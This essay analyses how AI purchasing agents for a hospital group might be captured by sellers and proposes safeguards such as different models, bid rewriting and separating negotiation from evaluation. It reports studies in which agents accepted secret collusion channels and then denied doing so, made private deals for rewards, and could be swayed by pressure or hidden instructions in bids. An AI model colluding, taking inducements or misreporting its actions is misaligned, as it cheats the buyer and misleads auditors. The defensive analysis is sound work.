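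In the card game, players can challenge each other's claims. When agents shared a secret channel, their challenge rate fell from 97.6% to 30.7% and their scores roughly tripled. A side deal in procurement might look fairly similar, with the purchasing agent no longer questioning what the seller tells it. However, the gameplay tests used only small open models, and the agents' stated goal was to win. A purchasing agent's stated goal is to serve the buyer, which should make it less inclined to accept a side deal.

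Newer models did somewhat better, but not consistently. When the unfairness was stated, GPT-5.6 Sol accepted the private channel in 6% of trials, GPT-5.5 in 10% and Claude Sonnet 5 in none, while Claude Opus 5 accepted it every time. Under neutral wording, all four accepted it every time. These models now have successors. Zeng and Rudzicz then asked agents that had accepted a secret tool whether they had done so. The agent denied it in 72 of 456 cases, almost always when the observer could not check the record. An auditor should therefore rely on system records and give little weight to an agent's own account.

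### A seller's offer to the buyer's agent

In no known experiment does a seller offer a purchasing agent an inducement in return for an award, so the central case of a side deal seems to be untested. Two experiments from 2026 test something close to it, and their results suggest different conclusions.

In the more reassuring study, *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (Wang, 2026), an agent playing a senior associate at an audit firm estimated how much a client should set aside for things like unpaid customer bills. In one case the client had recorded 850,000 dollars, while the audit team expected about 1.95 million. After the agent gave its estimate, a partner in the firm, a colleague, a reviewer from another firm or the client's chief financial officer told it that the figure was too high or too low, without giving any new evidence. In some trials the financial officer added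 that the client would soon be hiring and had been impressed with the agent's work.

Like a seller in procurement, the client wants a favourable judgement from someone who is supposed to be independent. Wang tested recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, in twelve combinations of model and reasoning effort. The financial officer's plain request for a lower figure failed in all 252 trials with the GPT-6 models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, which puts the true success rate below 2%. It succeeded in about a third of trials with Claude Haiku 5.5 and a quarter with the Qwen models.

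Hints at a career benefit did not make agents more compliant in any setting. Wang pooled two hints, one from the client about a job and one from the partner about promotion, and compared them with irrelevant remarks of the same length. The career hints made agents 41 percentage points more likely to escalate the matter and 59 points more likely to name the hint as a threat to independence. Both hints also included praise for the agent, which may explain part of its greater firmness about the estimate.

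This is the best available evidence that a crude bribe would fail with a strong model. But the offer was only a hint at a job, with no explicit exchange, and software cannot take a job. The agent also had a role in which independence from the client is a well-known rule. I don't know whether a model would be as strict when buying surgical gloves.

The reviewer from another firm, who had no visible stake, changed the agent's estimate in at least some trials in eleven of the twelve settings, again without offering evidence. A purchasing agent might similarly discount a seller's claim but accept the same claim from a consultant, without knowing that the seller pays the consultant.

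In the second experiment, Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026, *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*) had six models play a game in which players contribute to a common pot and elect a manager. Once the manager received a salary, every model except GPT-4o began making private deals to win or keep the role. The type of reward might explain why the results differed from those of the audit experiment. A job offer does nothing for an auditing agent's task, whereas a salary improves a player's result in the game. If so, a seller who can raise the purchasing agent's performance score would be more dangerous than one who offers it money. That is a guess, as the two experiments differ in many other ways.

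Existing tests of purchasing and bargaining agents could be adapted to find out. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026), the buyer's own employees put pressure on a procurement bot by mentioning a tight budget, an urgent delivery or a manager's verbal approval. In *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, the other side applies the pressure. That test also checks whether the agent refuses its principal's reasonable requests, so that it cannot pass by refusing everything.

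*SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) defines loyalty as never committing the principal to terms worse than the principal's limit. This definition would miss most of the hospital's losses. If the hospital's limit is 45,000 euros, an agent passes even if it pays 44,000 for something the seller would have sold for 40,000. A better experiment would fix the value of each offer in advance, let the seller with the worse offer propose something that improves the agent's score, and count how often the agent accepts at the buyer's expense. Researchers would need 99 trials with no captured awards to rule out a capture rate of 3% or higher with 95% confidence, for one model and one kind of inducement.

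## Using different foundation models for buyer and seller

The simplest safeguard to state is that a purchasing agent should run on a different foundation model from the seller agents it deals with. It is aimed at unintended preference more than at bribery. A shared model could favour a seller through the agent's taste in prose, through rehearsal, or through a shared sense of what a fair price is. (When one AI reviews another, a shared model raises the separate problem of correlated errors.)

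The taste in prose is self-preference, which researchers have measured many times.

A seller who has access to the buyer's model can rehearse the negotiation. The seller gives a copy of the model the instructions a hospital would probably write, tries a hundred opening quotes on it and keeps the one that earns the most. No published experiment seems to isolate the effect of such rehearsal. Sellers can do this whatever model their own agent runs on, since anyone with a paid account can practise against a commercial model. Keeping the name of its model secret would therefore protect the hospital better than making sure that the seller uses a different one.

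Two agents may also settle on a focal price, a figure each side picks because it expects the other to find it natural. In the earlier example, the seller would accept 40,000 euros but opens at 50,000. If the hospital's agent opens at 38,000 and both models tend to split the difference, they will agree on 44,000. The hospital then pays 4,000 euros more than the seller would have accepted, although neither agent has done anything improper. Researchers have observed focal prices among competing sellers and a tendency towards even splits between buyers and sellers.

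### Self-preference in hiring

The most detailed evidence from a setting like procurement comes from recruitment. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) took 2,245 résumés that job seekers had written before language models became common and had several models rewrite the short summary at the top of each, using the rest of the résumé. An evaluating model then compared its own summary with one of the same person by the applicant or another model, shown in random order, and picked the stronger.

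A preference for the AI summary would prove little on its own, because that summary might simply be better written. Xu and colleagues told the models to keep to the usual length of the human summaries, 32 to 84 words. They then used a regression to control for features such as tone, grammar, vocabulary and how closely a summary matched the rest of the résumé. As a separate check, 18 people each compared 30 pairs without knowing who had written each summary.

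With textual features held constant, the five largest models showed a self-preference of 67% to 82% over human writing. This figure is the probability that a model picks its own text minus the probability that it picks the human's, so at 82%, GPT-4o would pick its own summary 91% of the time and the applicant's 9%. The small model Mistral-7B scored 28%, and the smallest model tested showed no clear preference. Xu and colleagues compared three models with the human judges, and all three kept choosing their own text even where people thought the applicant's was better.

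To see how this would affect applicants, the researchers simulated shortlisting 30 times in each of 24 occupations. Each pool contained two résumés from each of five candidates, one with a human-written summary and one with a summary by the evaluating model, and the model shortlisted four of the ten for interviews. Résumés with the model's summary were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted. The advantage was largest in fields like sales and accounting and smallest in agriculture and the car trade.

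Xu and colleagues tested two remedies. One was to instruct the evaluating model to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the text. The other was to take a majority vote among that model and two very small models with little self-preference.

| Self-preference against human text | GPT-4o | LLaMA-3.3-70B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 82% | 79% | 72% |
| Instruction to ignore the author | 61% | 30% | 60% |
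| Majority vote with two small models | 30% | 23% | 29% |

The vote worked better, but I would hesitate to copy it for contracts. Very small models may judge bids poorly, and a panel would also look less biased if two of its three members voted almost at random.

Self-preference was weaker and less consistent when the rival text came from another model. DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own summaries by 12 percentage points over GPT-4o's and by 15.5 over LLaMA's, while GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek's summaries to its own. As a safeguard, changing the hospital's model can therefore remove a preference for one particular model's prose, but not a preference for AI prose that all models share.

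### A shared taste for AI prose

The shared preference seems to be the much larger of the two. In *AI-AI Bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) gave five models pairs of descriptions of the same product, scientific paper or film, one written by a person and the other by a model. The five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones 77% to 95% of the time, while human judges chose them 36% of the time.

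*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed the data to test whether each model had an extra preference for its own writing. On average, a model's own text gained 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6, so the true effect could be zero. The analysis would very probably have detected an effect of five points. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, but anyone can repeat the calculation from the public counts. All five models date from 2024 or earlier.

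Later studies that Żatuchin cites found mixed results. Yang and colleagues (2026) tested 20 AI judges on pairs of equal quality and found that eight favoured their own text and nine marked it down. Awuni and colleagues (2026) found that judges raised the scores of other models from their own family by 3.4 to 8.4 points. A hospital might therefore gain a little by using a purchasing agent from a different model family than its sellers use. But whichever developer it chose, it would still undervalue a small supplier whose owner writes bids by hand.

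How far this result applies to supplier proposals depends on how much of the score rests on prose. The résumé experiment probably overstates the effect, because the models compared two short texts about the same person that differed mainly in style. A bid also contains a price, delivery dates and certificates. In addition, a forced choice shows which text a model ranks higher, but not by how much. An evaluator who follows the British procedure marks each bid against fixed criteria, so a slight preference that decides nine forced choices out of ten might be worth only half a mark.

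Suppose the hospital gives up to 60 points for price, in proportion to the lowest bid, and up to 40 for quality. A bid of 44,000 euros then scores 5.5 points less on price than one of 40,000, so it would need more than 5.5 extra quality points from its style to win. That seems unlikely for surgical gloves, where there is little to write about, but more plausible for cleaning or consultancy, where most of the quality score comes from written answers. In any close contest, a much smaller bias would be enough.

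The hiring study's test of polished summaries does transfer well to purchasing, because suppliers will often write a draft and ask a model to polish it. Xu and colleagues found that most models still favoured the versions they had polished over the originals, though less strongly.

### Bargaining within and across model families

Wording matters less when agents negotiate terms. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) reports on 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The buyer knew whether demand would be high or low, and the seller did not. The two agents had up to ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a total payment. The researchers measured the buyer's share of the joint gain from the deal.

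The table gives the buyer's share for each developer's strongest model in the study.

| Buyer's model | GPT-5.2 sells | Gemini-3-Pro sells | Qwen3-Max sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 38% | 43% | 66% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 54% | 54% | 79% |
| Qwen3-Max | 59% | 61% | 91% |

Sharing a model favoured the seller when both sides used GPT-5.2 and strongly favoured the buyer when both used Qwen3-Max. A hospital using GPT-5.2 with sellers that also used it would have done better with either of the other models. If the sellers used Qwen3-Max, the hospital's best choice was also Qwen3-Max, and a rule against sharing a model would have left it 12 to 25 percentage points worse off.

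On average, the buyer's share was almost the same whether or not the seller used the same model: 61.1% in the three same-model pairings and 60.5% in the six mixed ones. Each model's average results as a buyer and as a seller also predict the same-model results to within three points, so any special effect of facing one's own model is probably small. Only three models were tested, and all of them now have successors. Still, this is the most direct evidence on the safeguard, and it suggests that the hospital should ask how well a model buys before asking whether the seller uses it too.

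Liang and Xu report that when two models swapped buyer and seller roles, the buyer's share changed by 7 points between GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max, by 11 between GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Pro, and by 18 between Gemini-3-Pro and Qwen3-Max. Differences between developers remained when the agents could exchange only numbers, so persuasive language can't be the whole explanation.

The agents' patience, meaning how heavily their instructions told them to discount a later deal, mattered more than the choice of developer. In the mixed pairings, buyers got 81% of the gain when they were the patient side and 46% when the seller was. Both sides knew these settings in the researchers' game, but real negotiators usually would not.

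All nine models also moved the outcome towards an even split. When the seller was patient and the buyer impatient, the buyer should in theory have won about 13% of the gain, but buyers facing a seller that ran on the same model won 40%. When the buyer was patient and the seller impatient, buyers should have won 91% but won 71%. If a sense of fairness causes this, models from three developers share it, and switching developers would not stop the hospital's buyer from splitting the difference with a seller who opened too high.

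### Focal prices among sellers

The clearest examples of focal prices come from experiments on competing sellers, where the danger is collusion rather than capture. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) had cheap models from four developers set prices in markets with four sellers. Every Gemini seller opened at 3.00 and every Claude seller at 2.50, in 220 cases each. The competitive price was 1.33, and the price that would have maximized the sellers' combined earnings was 2.05. Two sellers using the same model can therefore match prices on the first move without communicating.

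Mixing models among sellers did not reliably lower prices. When two sellers used Gemini and two used Claude, they captured 92% of the extra profit available from perfect collusion, compared with an average of 76% when all four used Gemini or all four used Claude. When each seller used a model from a different developer, they captured 2%, compared with an average of 40% across the single-model markets. That second difference is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of mixtures tested.

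Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) studied other differences between AI agents in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*. Two patient sellers running on the same open model, DeepSeek-R1, kept prices 22% above the competitive level. The markup fell to 10% when one seller cared only about the short term, and to 7% when one had less access to its rival's past prices. Pairing a large version of the model with a smaller one left the markup at 21%, because the large model led and the small one followed.

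Differences in aims and information weakened collusion, while a difference in model size did not. The hospital has little control over which models its sellers use, but it can limit what they learn about each other's prices.

### The costs of a different model

A hospital that switches models to avoid using the same one as its sellers may end up with a worse negotiator. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had agents bargain over electronics, cars and houses. When the seller had a strong model, buyers with weak models paid 1% to 2% more than buyers with strong ones. Sellers with weak models lost more, earning 9.5% less on average. Weaker models also exceeded their budgets more often. Qwen2.5-7B did so in nearly 12% of cases, compared with under 2% for DeepSeek-R1.

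If the hospital paid 2% more on its 80 million euros of purchases, it would lose 1.6 million euros a year, nearly seven times the 240,000 it loses to capture. The models in that experiment are old and the gaps between them were wide, so switching between two current leading models should cost far less. But even if switching ended all capture, the hospital would still lose money overall if its prices rose by more than 0.3%.

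A hospital might not notice if its purchasing agent ran on a weaker model than the seller's. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents traded the belongings of 69 of the company's employees. In some runs, the company secretly gave some people its smallest model, Haiku 4.5, and others its strongest at the time, Opus 4.5. Buyers with Opus paid $2.45 less for the same item, on an average price of about $20. Yet people rated the fairness of the two models' deals almost identically, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one of these runs and Opus in the other, 11 preferred the results of the Haiku run. This was an office experiment with volunteers, but it suggests that staff satisfaction is a poor test of a purchasing agent.

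Very weak models can also accept contracts that lose money. In Liang and Xu's experiments, at least one side did so in 19.2% of negotiations between the weakest models, compared with 0.6% for the middle tier and none for the strongest.

A rule requiring different models also requires the hospital to know which model the seller is running, but the hospital sees only messages and prices. A seller can name one model and use another, switch models partway through, or draft a bid with one and edit it with another. A seller that rents its agent may not know which model it is using, because the software vendor can replace the model without telling customers.

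The hospital's own model could not reliably tell whether the seller was using the same model. Żatuchin cites two studies that found no consistent ability among ten models to recognise their own writing, while Xu and colleagues cite earlier work in which models could do it. In principle, the company hosting the seller's model could sign each message to certify where it came from, but the signature would not show whether another model had worked out the strategy beforehand.

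The small number of developers makes the rule even harder to apply. Suppose three developers each supply a third of sellers, and five sellers bid for a contract. There is an 87% chance that at least one uses the hospital's developer. In 62% of such tenders, the bidders would use all three developers, so the hospital couldn't avoid an overlap by switching developers.

### Banning, disclosing, rewriting and testing

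Banning sellers from using the same model as the hospital is the most drastic way to apply the safeguard and probably the worst. The hospital can't enforce the ban against sellers who lie, and excluding honest ones would leave fewer bidders. In Keppo and colleagues' experiments, prices were 11% above the competitive level with four sellers but only 3% with five. Losing a bidder could easily cost the hospital more than the bias the ban was meant to prevent.

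A cheaper safeguard is for the hospital to ask sellers which models drafted and negotiated their offers. Sellers have less reason to lie if the hospital promises not to reject anyone for the answer. Over time, it can check whether sellers using one model win more often than their prices and quality explain. The hospital should be more careful about what it discloses to sellers. Xu and colleagues suggest requiring employers to say whether they use AI to screen résumés. A hospital could similarly say whether it uses AI to screen bids without naming the model, though a determined seller might guess the model from the agent's replies.

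One model can rewrite every offer in the same plain style, including those written by people, before the purchasing agent scores them. This directly addresses the agent's preference for AI prose. Chen and colleagues (2025), as summarised by Żatuchin, found that rewriting both answers in one style cut self-preference by a third to a half.

Rewriting can change the meaning. "We aim to deliver within five days" may become "delivers within five days", which is a firmer promise than the supplier made. The hospital should keep the originals and have a person compare them with the rewritten versions before awarding a large contract. Prices and dates need no rewriting if sellers enter them in fixed fields. Rewriting does not stop sellers from rehearsing or agents from splitting the difference.

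The hospital can test for bias without sellers' cooperation by taking the facts from old proposals, having several models and a person write each one up, and counting how often the winner changes when only the wording does. It should show the offers in different orders, because in the data that Żatuchin reanalysed, removing the choices that depended on order changed some results by up to 42 percentage points. It should also use more models rather than more repetitions, because Żatuchin estimates that eight models with 200 trials per pairing would detect a five-point own-model bias about as reliably as five models with 3,000.

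Bargaining needs to be tested separately. In *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 13 agents negotiate with a simulated opponent whose secret price limit the researchers knew, so they could calculate how much of the available gain each agent won. The leading models closed deals at about the same rate but differed in how much they gained, so a hospital that counted only completed deals would miss the difference. Liang and Xu recommend simulating negotiations between the specific pair of models before delegating real ones. The hospital would have to repeat the test whenever its vendor updated the model.

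For the hospital, I would start with testing and rewriting, add disclosure because it costs little, and leave out the ban. The hospital should choose the model that buys best against a range of sellers' models. If two candidates get prices within about 0.3% of each other, the one that scores offers with less bias is the better choice.

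## Separating negotiation, evaluation and control of the settings

Choosing a better or less biased model does not reduce the power of the agent that runs on it. An agent that negotiates with a seller, scores the seller's offer and awards the contract can favour that seller at any step, and nobody else is involved who might object. Human organisations deal with this through separation of duties, which divides a process so that no one can complete a transaction alone. In a typical company, one employee orders the goods, another confirms that they arrived and a third pays the invoice. An employee who wants to pay a friend for goods that never came needs a colleague's help.

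### What procurement law already separates

Public procurement separates decisions in time as well as between people. The buyer fixes the award criteria before anyone opens an offer, because an official who has read the offers can pick criteria that suit one of them. When a purchase involves negotiation, Article 29 of Directive 2014/24, the main EU law on public contracts, lets the buyer negotiate improvements to the offers but not the minimum requirements or the award criteria. For example, a seller may offer faster delivery but may not negotiate how much weight the buyer gives to delivery time.

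The directive still applies, but in September 2026 the European Commission proposed a regulation to replace it. The EU institutions aim to finish negotiating the new law by the end of 2027, according to National Law Review's *EU Public Procurement Act*. Today's open procedure, in which any supplier may bid, does not allow negotiation. According to Mondaq's *New EU Public Procurement Regulation Replaces 2014 Directives* (2026), the proposal would make it the main procedure and let buyers use it with or without negotiation. If that change is adopted, far more public purchases could include a negotiation, and it would matter more who scores the offers afterwards.

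A US statute requires federal agencies to evaluate proposals solely on the factors specified in the call for offers. However, the contracting officer traditionally both leads discussions with bidders and picks the winner, unless the head of the agency appoints someone else to choose. Britain's Procurement Act 2023 lets a buyer refine its criteria during a competition if the tender documents said it might, but only before it invites final tenders.

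The separation of negotiators from evaluators comes mostly from practice, as none of these laws contains a general rule that they must be different people. The British GCA guide tells evaluators to complete a conflict-of-interest form at the start and allows only one approved route for correspondence with suppliers. A moderator also looks for comments suggesting that an evaluator considered matters outside the bid, such as past experience with the supplier.

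### Why dividing information limits side deals

Tirole's model of a bribed supervisor has only one supervisor. In *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (1999), Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort asked what changes when a government splits the job between two regulators, each of whom learns one part of what a firm wants to hide.

A single regulator who knows everything also knows how much the firm gains from silence, and can ask for a bribe of nearly that much. Two regulators each negotiate without knowing what the other has found or will report. Because the firm's gain from one regulator's silence depends on the other's report, neither knows how much to ask for. Asking for too much may end the deal, and asking for less means a smaller bribe, which the government can outbid with a smaller reward for honesty. This safeguard depends on the regulators keeping their findings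 from each other, because two who share them are in the same position as one regulator who knows everything.

In the earlier hospital group example, a seller could give an agent benefits worth at most 2,000 euros for a captured award. If the seller needs both a negotiator and an evaluator, it must split that amount between them. At a 2.5% chance of detection, the penalty needed to deter them falls from 80,000 euros for one supervisor to 40,000 for each of two, so the total stays the same. Adding a second supervisor therefore saves nothing in penalties if everyone knows the stakes. The saving that Laffont and Martimort found comes from keeping each supervisor uninformed about the stakes.

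Dividing information between agents also helps against manipulation, because a flattering message or a hidden instruction can sway only an agent that reads it. If the evaluator never reads the negotiation, a seller who sways the negotiator still has to find another way to influence the evaluator.

### How eleven points can move a contract

An evaluator can favour a seller simply by giving it a higher mark for quality than it deserves. Roberto Burguet and Yeon-Koo Che modelled this in *Competitive Procurement with Corruption* (2004). In their model, two firms compete for a contract by offering a price, a level of quality and a bribe, and the official who compares the offers can exaggerate the quality of one of them. The more efficient firm always wins when there is no corruption, but it sometimes loses when the official can exaggerate a lot, because to be sure of winning it would have to beat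 its rival's bribe as well as its offer.

Suppose the hospital again gives price a weight of 60% and quality 40%. An offer's price score is the lowest price offered divided by that offer's price, times 100, and evaluators score quality out of 100.

| Offer | Price score | Quality score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, at 36,000 euros | 100 | 70 | 88 |
| B, at 40,000 euros | 90 | 75 | 84 |
| B, with 11 points added for quality | 90 | 86 | 88.4 |

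Ten extra points for B would produce a tie, and eleven would give B the contract at a price 4,000 euros higher. The evaluator could also raise B by six points and lower A by five. B would then win by 86.4 to 86, and each change would be small enough to pass for an honest difference of opinion.

Burguet and Che conclude that a buyer who fears this kind of corruption should give quality less weight relative to price. In the example, B needs more than 18 extra points when quality counts for 30% of the score, just over 10 at 40%, and just over 5 at 50%. The EU proposal would instead require quality to make up at least 30% of the score, and at least 50% for labour-intensive contracts such as cleaning, unless the buyer justified an exception. There is good reason for this, since the cheapest cleaner may clean badly, but it would make a captured evaluator more dangerous.

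AI-written bids may also make it easier for a biased evaluator to change the result. In *AI and procurement*, the British procurement lawyer Anja Beriro expects answers to become very similar when every bidder feeds the same tender documents to a model. If unbiased scores differ by only two or three points, a small bias could decide who wins the contract.

A person who controls the weights can achieve the same result without changing any marks. B wins on its honest marks if the weight on price falls below one third. At 30%, for example, B leads 79.5 to 79. Anyone who checked the evaluator's marks would find nothing wrong.

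### A purchasing agent in three parts

The hospital could replace its single agent with two language models, one to negotiate and one to evaluate quality, and a short program that only adds up the scores.

| Part | What it receives | What the hospital keeps from it |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiator | Specification, price limit, sellers' messages | Quality scores, the evaluator's notes |
| Quality evaluator | Criteria, descriptions of each score, sellers' written answers without their names | Prices, the negotiation, the negotiator's notes |
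| Scoring program | Final prices, quality scores, weights | Everything else |

People should set the criteria and weights before the negotiator contacts anyone. Beriro advises particular caution about letting AI create criteria, questions and scoring methods. The simplest way to commit to the weights is to send them to every bidder. A private company that wants to keep them secret can instead send a cryptographic hash of the file containing them, a short string that changes if anyone alters the file. After the award, the company reveals the file so bidders can check that it matches the hash. The file should also contain a long random number, because otherwise a bidder could work out the weights by hashing all 101 whole-number percentage splits between price and quality and seeing which one matches.

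When the talks end, the negotiator enters the agreed terms in fixed fields, such as price, delivery time and length of warranty. It is not allowed to add comments like "very cooperative supplier". Sellers upload their written answers themselves, so the negotiator cannot edit them. A program then removes the sellers' names and shuffles the offers. The negotiator could still mark a favoured offer through the fixed fields, for instance with a delivery time of 23 days instead of 21, so the program should round values where the hospital doesn't need the precision.

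Hiding prices from the evaluator makes it harder for it to favour a seller. An evaluator that can see both prices can work out that B needs more than ten extra points. Without the prices it has to guess, and it risks adding too few points or so many that they look odd. The hospital can also make inflated marks harder to justify. GCA recommends score descriptions that refer to evidence, and warns against labels like "below par" that each evaluator may read differently. The hospital could require the evaluator to quote the passage in the bid that supports each mark, and a program could check that the passage exists.

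The evaluator should score each offer in a new session, with no memory of other offers or earlier purchases. This fits the British rule against comparing bids with each other, and it also limits the harm from prompt injection. A seller can still hide an instruction to the evaluator in its own bid, but that instruction can no longer lower a competitor's score.

Shared memory would undo most of this separation. Many agents keep notes between tasks or search a common store of past work. If the negotiator can save "prefer B for imaging equipment" where the evaluator will find it, the two are in effect one agent. The *Sticky Collusion* experiment offers some evidence for starting with new agents, which accepted far fewer verdicts that lacked the required log than agents that had learned to collude.

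No published experiment seems to compare a divided purchasing agent with a single one, so the case for dividing it rests mainly on theory and human practice. *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* gives a reason for caution, because in its simulated governments Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced severe corruption most often under the template with separate branches. But those branches could send each other messages, which the hospital's negotiator and evaluator could not do.

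For standard goods, the hospital may not need a quality evaluator at all. It can set minimum requirements for surgical gloves, have a program check the certificates, and accept the cheapest offer that passes. This takes Burguet and Che's advice to its limit, because there is no quality score to inflate. Whoever writes the minimum requirements then has the power to favour a seller.

### What the evaluator misses

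An evaluator that never sees the negotiation misses useful information. Suppose the negotiator asks B whether it can deliver in two weeks, and B replies that it should be able to if its factory reopens on time. The evaluator sees only "14 days" in the delivery field. A human buyer who heard B's reply would probably mark B down for reliability, but the evaluator has no reason to.

A partial remedy could draw on British practice, in which the written clarifications that the GCA guide allows become part of the contract. The hospital's negotiator could choose from a fixed list of concerns, such as "delivery date in doubt". Software would then send the same question to every seller, because a captured negotiator could otherwise cast doubt only on the favoured seller's rivals. The evaluator would read the answers, but would still miss tone, hesitation and any concern not on the list.

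Separation also leaves the negotiation itself unguarded, so it protects the choice between sellers much better than the price each seller gets. If the negotiator accepts 44,000 euros from a seller who would have taken 40,000, the scoring program receives 44,000 as the final price and scores it correctly. If that is still the best offer, an honest evaluation will still lead the buyer to overpay.

### Why two copies of one model are a weak separation

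The cheapest way to separate negotiation from evaluation is to run the same model twice with different instructions, but the copies would have the same weaknesses. Suppose one kind of false claim fools each model in 20% of cases. If the two models fail independently, a seller who makes the claim in both the negotiation and the written bid fools both in 4% of cases. If they fail on exactly the same cases, the seller fools both in 20%, and the second model adds no protection. The rate for real pairs of models is presumably somewhere between 4% and 20%.

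Laffont and Martimort's result depends on each official's ignorance of the other, and this ignorance is weaker when the negotiator and evaluator are copies of the same model. Human officials cannot be sure what the other will do, but a negotiator can predict how its copy will respond to an unusual delivery time by considering how it would respond itself, and it will often be right. The two copies could therefore settle on a signal without exchanging a message. Whether current models do this in procurement is unknown.

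Two copies of the same model with different information are still better than one agent with all of it. A seller's flattery cannot sway a copy that has not read it, even if both copies share the same weaknesses. A hospital that can make only one improvement at a time should therefore separate the information first and add a second model later.

### Who may change the settings

Separating the negotiating and evaluating agents does little good if one administrator can rewrite the instructions of both. By the earlier calculations, an edit that steers all 60 captured awards to one seller could be worth up to 120,000 euros a year to the person who makes it. That is far more than anyone could offer for a single score, so dividing duties among the people who run the software is at least as important as dividing them among the agents.

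One person should propose any change to the weights or criteria, and another, from outside the purchasing department, should approve it. A change should apply only to purchases for which the hospital has not yet contacted sellers. The same rules should apply to the list of suppliers that the agent invites, since that list can exclude a rival before the scoring starts. For recurring purchases, where suppliers join a pool in advance, the proposed EU regulation would have the buyer select at random if too many came forward for one contract.

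Whoever chooses the model can also influence awards. An administrator could test three models on old tenders, see that one favours a certain supplier's style, and recommend it on other grounds. The software vendor has the same power whenever it replaces the model. The hospital should treat a new model version as a change of settings, have a second person approve it, and rerun past tenders to see which winners change.

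Someone can rerun a software evaluation until the seller they favor wins, much more easily than they could with a human panel. Models often give somewhat different scores on different runs. Suppose B's quality score is normally distributed around 75 with a standard deviation of 5 points, while A's stays at 70. B gains the ten extra points it needs in about 2% of runs. An administrator who can run the evaluation 50 times in private and keep one result has roughly a two-in-three chance of getting a win for B without changing any settings. The remedy is to fix the number of runs beforehand, say five, use the median score and record every run.

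Access to the log should also be divided. People who change settings should have no power over the record of those changes, because anyone who can delete records can hide an edit. Read access also needs limits, because a leak during the negotiation can help a seller raise its price. Suppose B had been ready to bid 35,000 euros. If someone with access to the live negotiation tells B that A has offered 36,000 and expects 70 points for quality, B can raise its price to 37,200 and still win by a fraction of a point. Auditors can usually wait to read the log until the award, when a leak is much less useful to sellers.

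A large hospital group has enough staff to divide these powers between purchasing, finance, IT and internal audit. A small clinic lacks the staff to do this and will probably rent the whole system from one vendor, but it could at least ask an outside accountant to approve changes to the weights.

### Albania's Diella

Albania's plan to use AI in public tenders shows that who controls the settings can matter more than whether the software is honest. In September 2025 the prime minister, Edi Rama, gave ministerial rank to Diella, a chatbot that had been helping citizens use the government's online portal since January. Firstpost reported that responsibility for awarding public tenders would pass gradually from the ministries to Diella. Shehu (2026), in *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania*, quotes Rama's promise that tenders would be "100% incorruptible". El País' *Albania, el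 laboratorio de Europa* reports his more modest claim that the government was delegating only the fast processing of data to Diella, not final decisions. According to the same article, the avatar told parliament that it has no relatives to favour and no friends to reward. That is true of the software, but not necessarily of the people who configure it.

Diella's role has stayed much smaller than its title suggests. Shehu found in February 2026 that it was technically still a chatbot. In September, Reida Kashta, the head of Albania's Public Procurement Agency, said that the procurement project was still in development and its technical specifications were barely finished, according to *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*, a news-agency report in the Uruguayan newspaper El País.

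Diella's legal status is also more limited. Thirty-nine opposition MPs asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the parts of two presidential decrees that mention the virtual minister. The court rejected the request on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons on 9 November. Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) reports that the court found the decrees had not made Diella a member of the cabinet. It described Diella as a platform with no legal personality and no capacity to act independently. Responsibility for anything an institution does through AI stays with the official or body to which the law gave the power, and institutions must be able to suspend a system if someone may have manipulated its data. 24 ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën* (2026) adds that two judges disagreed with the outcome. They wanted the court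 to decide the merits and argued that only a human being can hold a minister's office.

The ruling settles who answers for the system's results but not who may change its settings, and the criminal case shows why control over the settings matters. The National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) built Diella with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI and still runs it, along with managing the state's databases and IT systems. Tirana Times' *AKSHI Director Arrested in Major Corruption Probe* (2025) reported that in December 2025 the authorities imposed restrictions on eight people, including AKSHI's director, Mirlinda Karçanaj, and its deputy director.

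Prosecutors accuse senior AKSHI officials of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). They also suspect that a technology entrepreneur was kidnapped to make him drop appeals against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders. Courts have ordered the seizure of more than 40 million euros in assets. Tirana Times (2026) reported that on 26 August 2026 police arrested a businessman whom prosecutors consider one of two central figures.

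These are accusations, and no court has convicted anyone in the case. In August IntelliNews noted that prosecutors had not yet indicted any of the accused. In mid-November Karçanaj, by then the agency's former director, still had to report regularly to the prosecutors, according to Albeu's *Former AKSHI director Mirlinda Karçanaj appears at SPAK over tender case*. The contract to develop Diella was not among the suspect tenders, and no evidence shows that anyone used Diella, which was not yet evaluating tenders, to rig one.

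Albeu reports that prosecutors suspect the agency's two former heads of favouring companies through unlawfully set tender criteria. The alleged method could also work with an AI evaluator, which would apply such criteria like any others. If Diella comes to evaluate tenders, a body other than AKSHI should set the criteria, and AKSHI's own purchases should go through a system that AKSHI does not run.

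On 17 November 2026, the government announced a second system, Gjoni, to work alongside Diella (Kokonozi, 2026, *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual*). According to Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*, Rama said that Gjoni would concentrate on a range of procurement processes and that anyone with doubts would be able to check the process by hand. Such a check would help losing bidders, provided it covers the criteria and settings as well as the scores.

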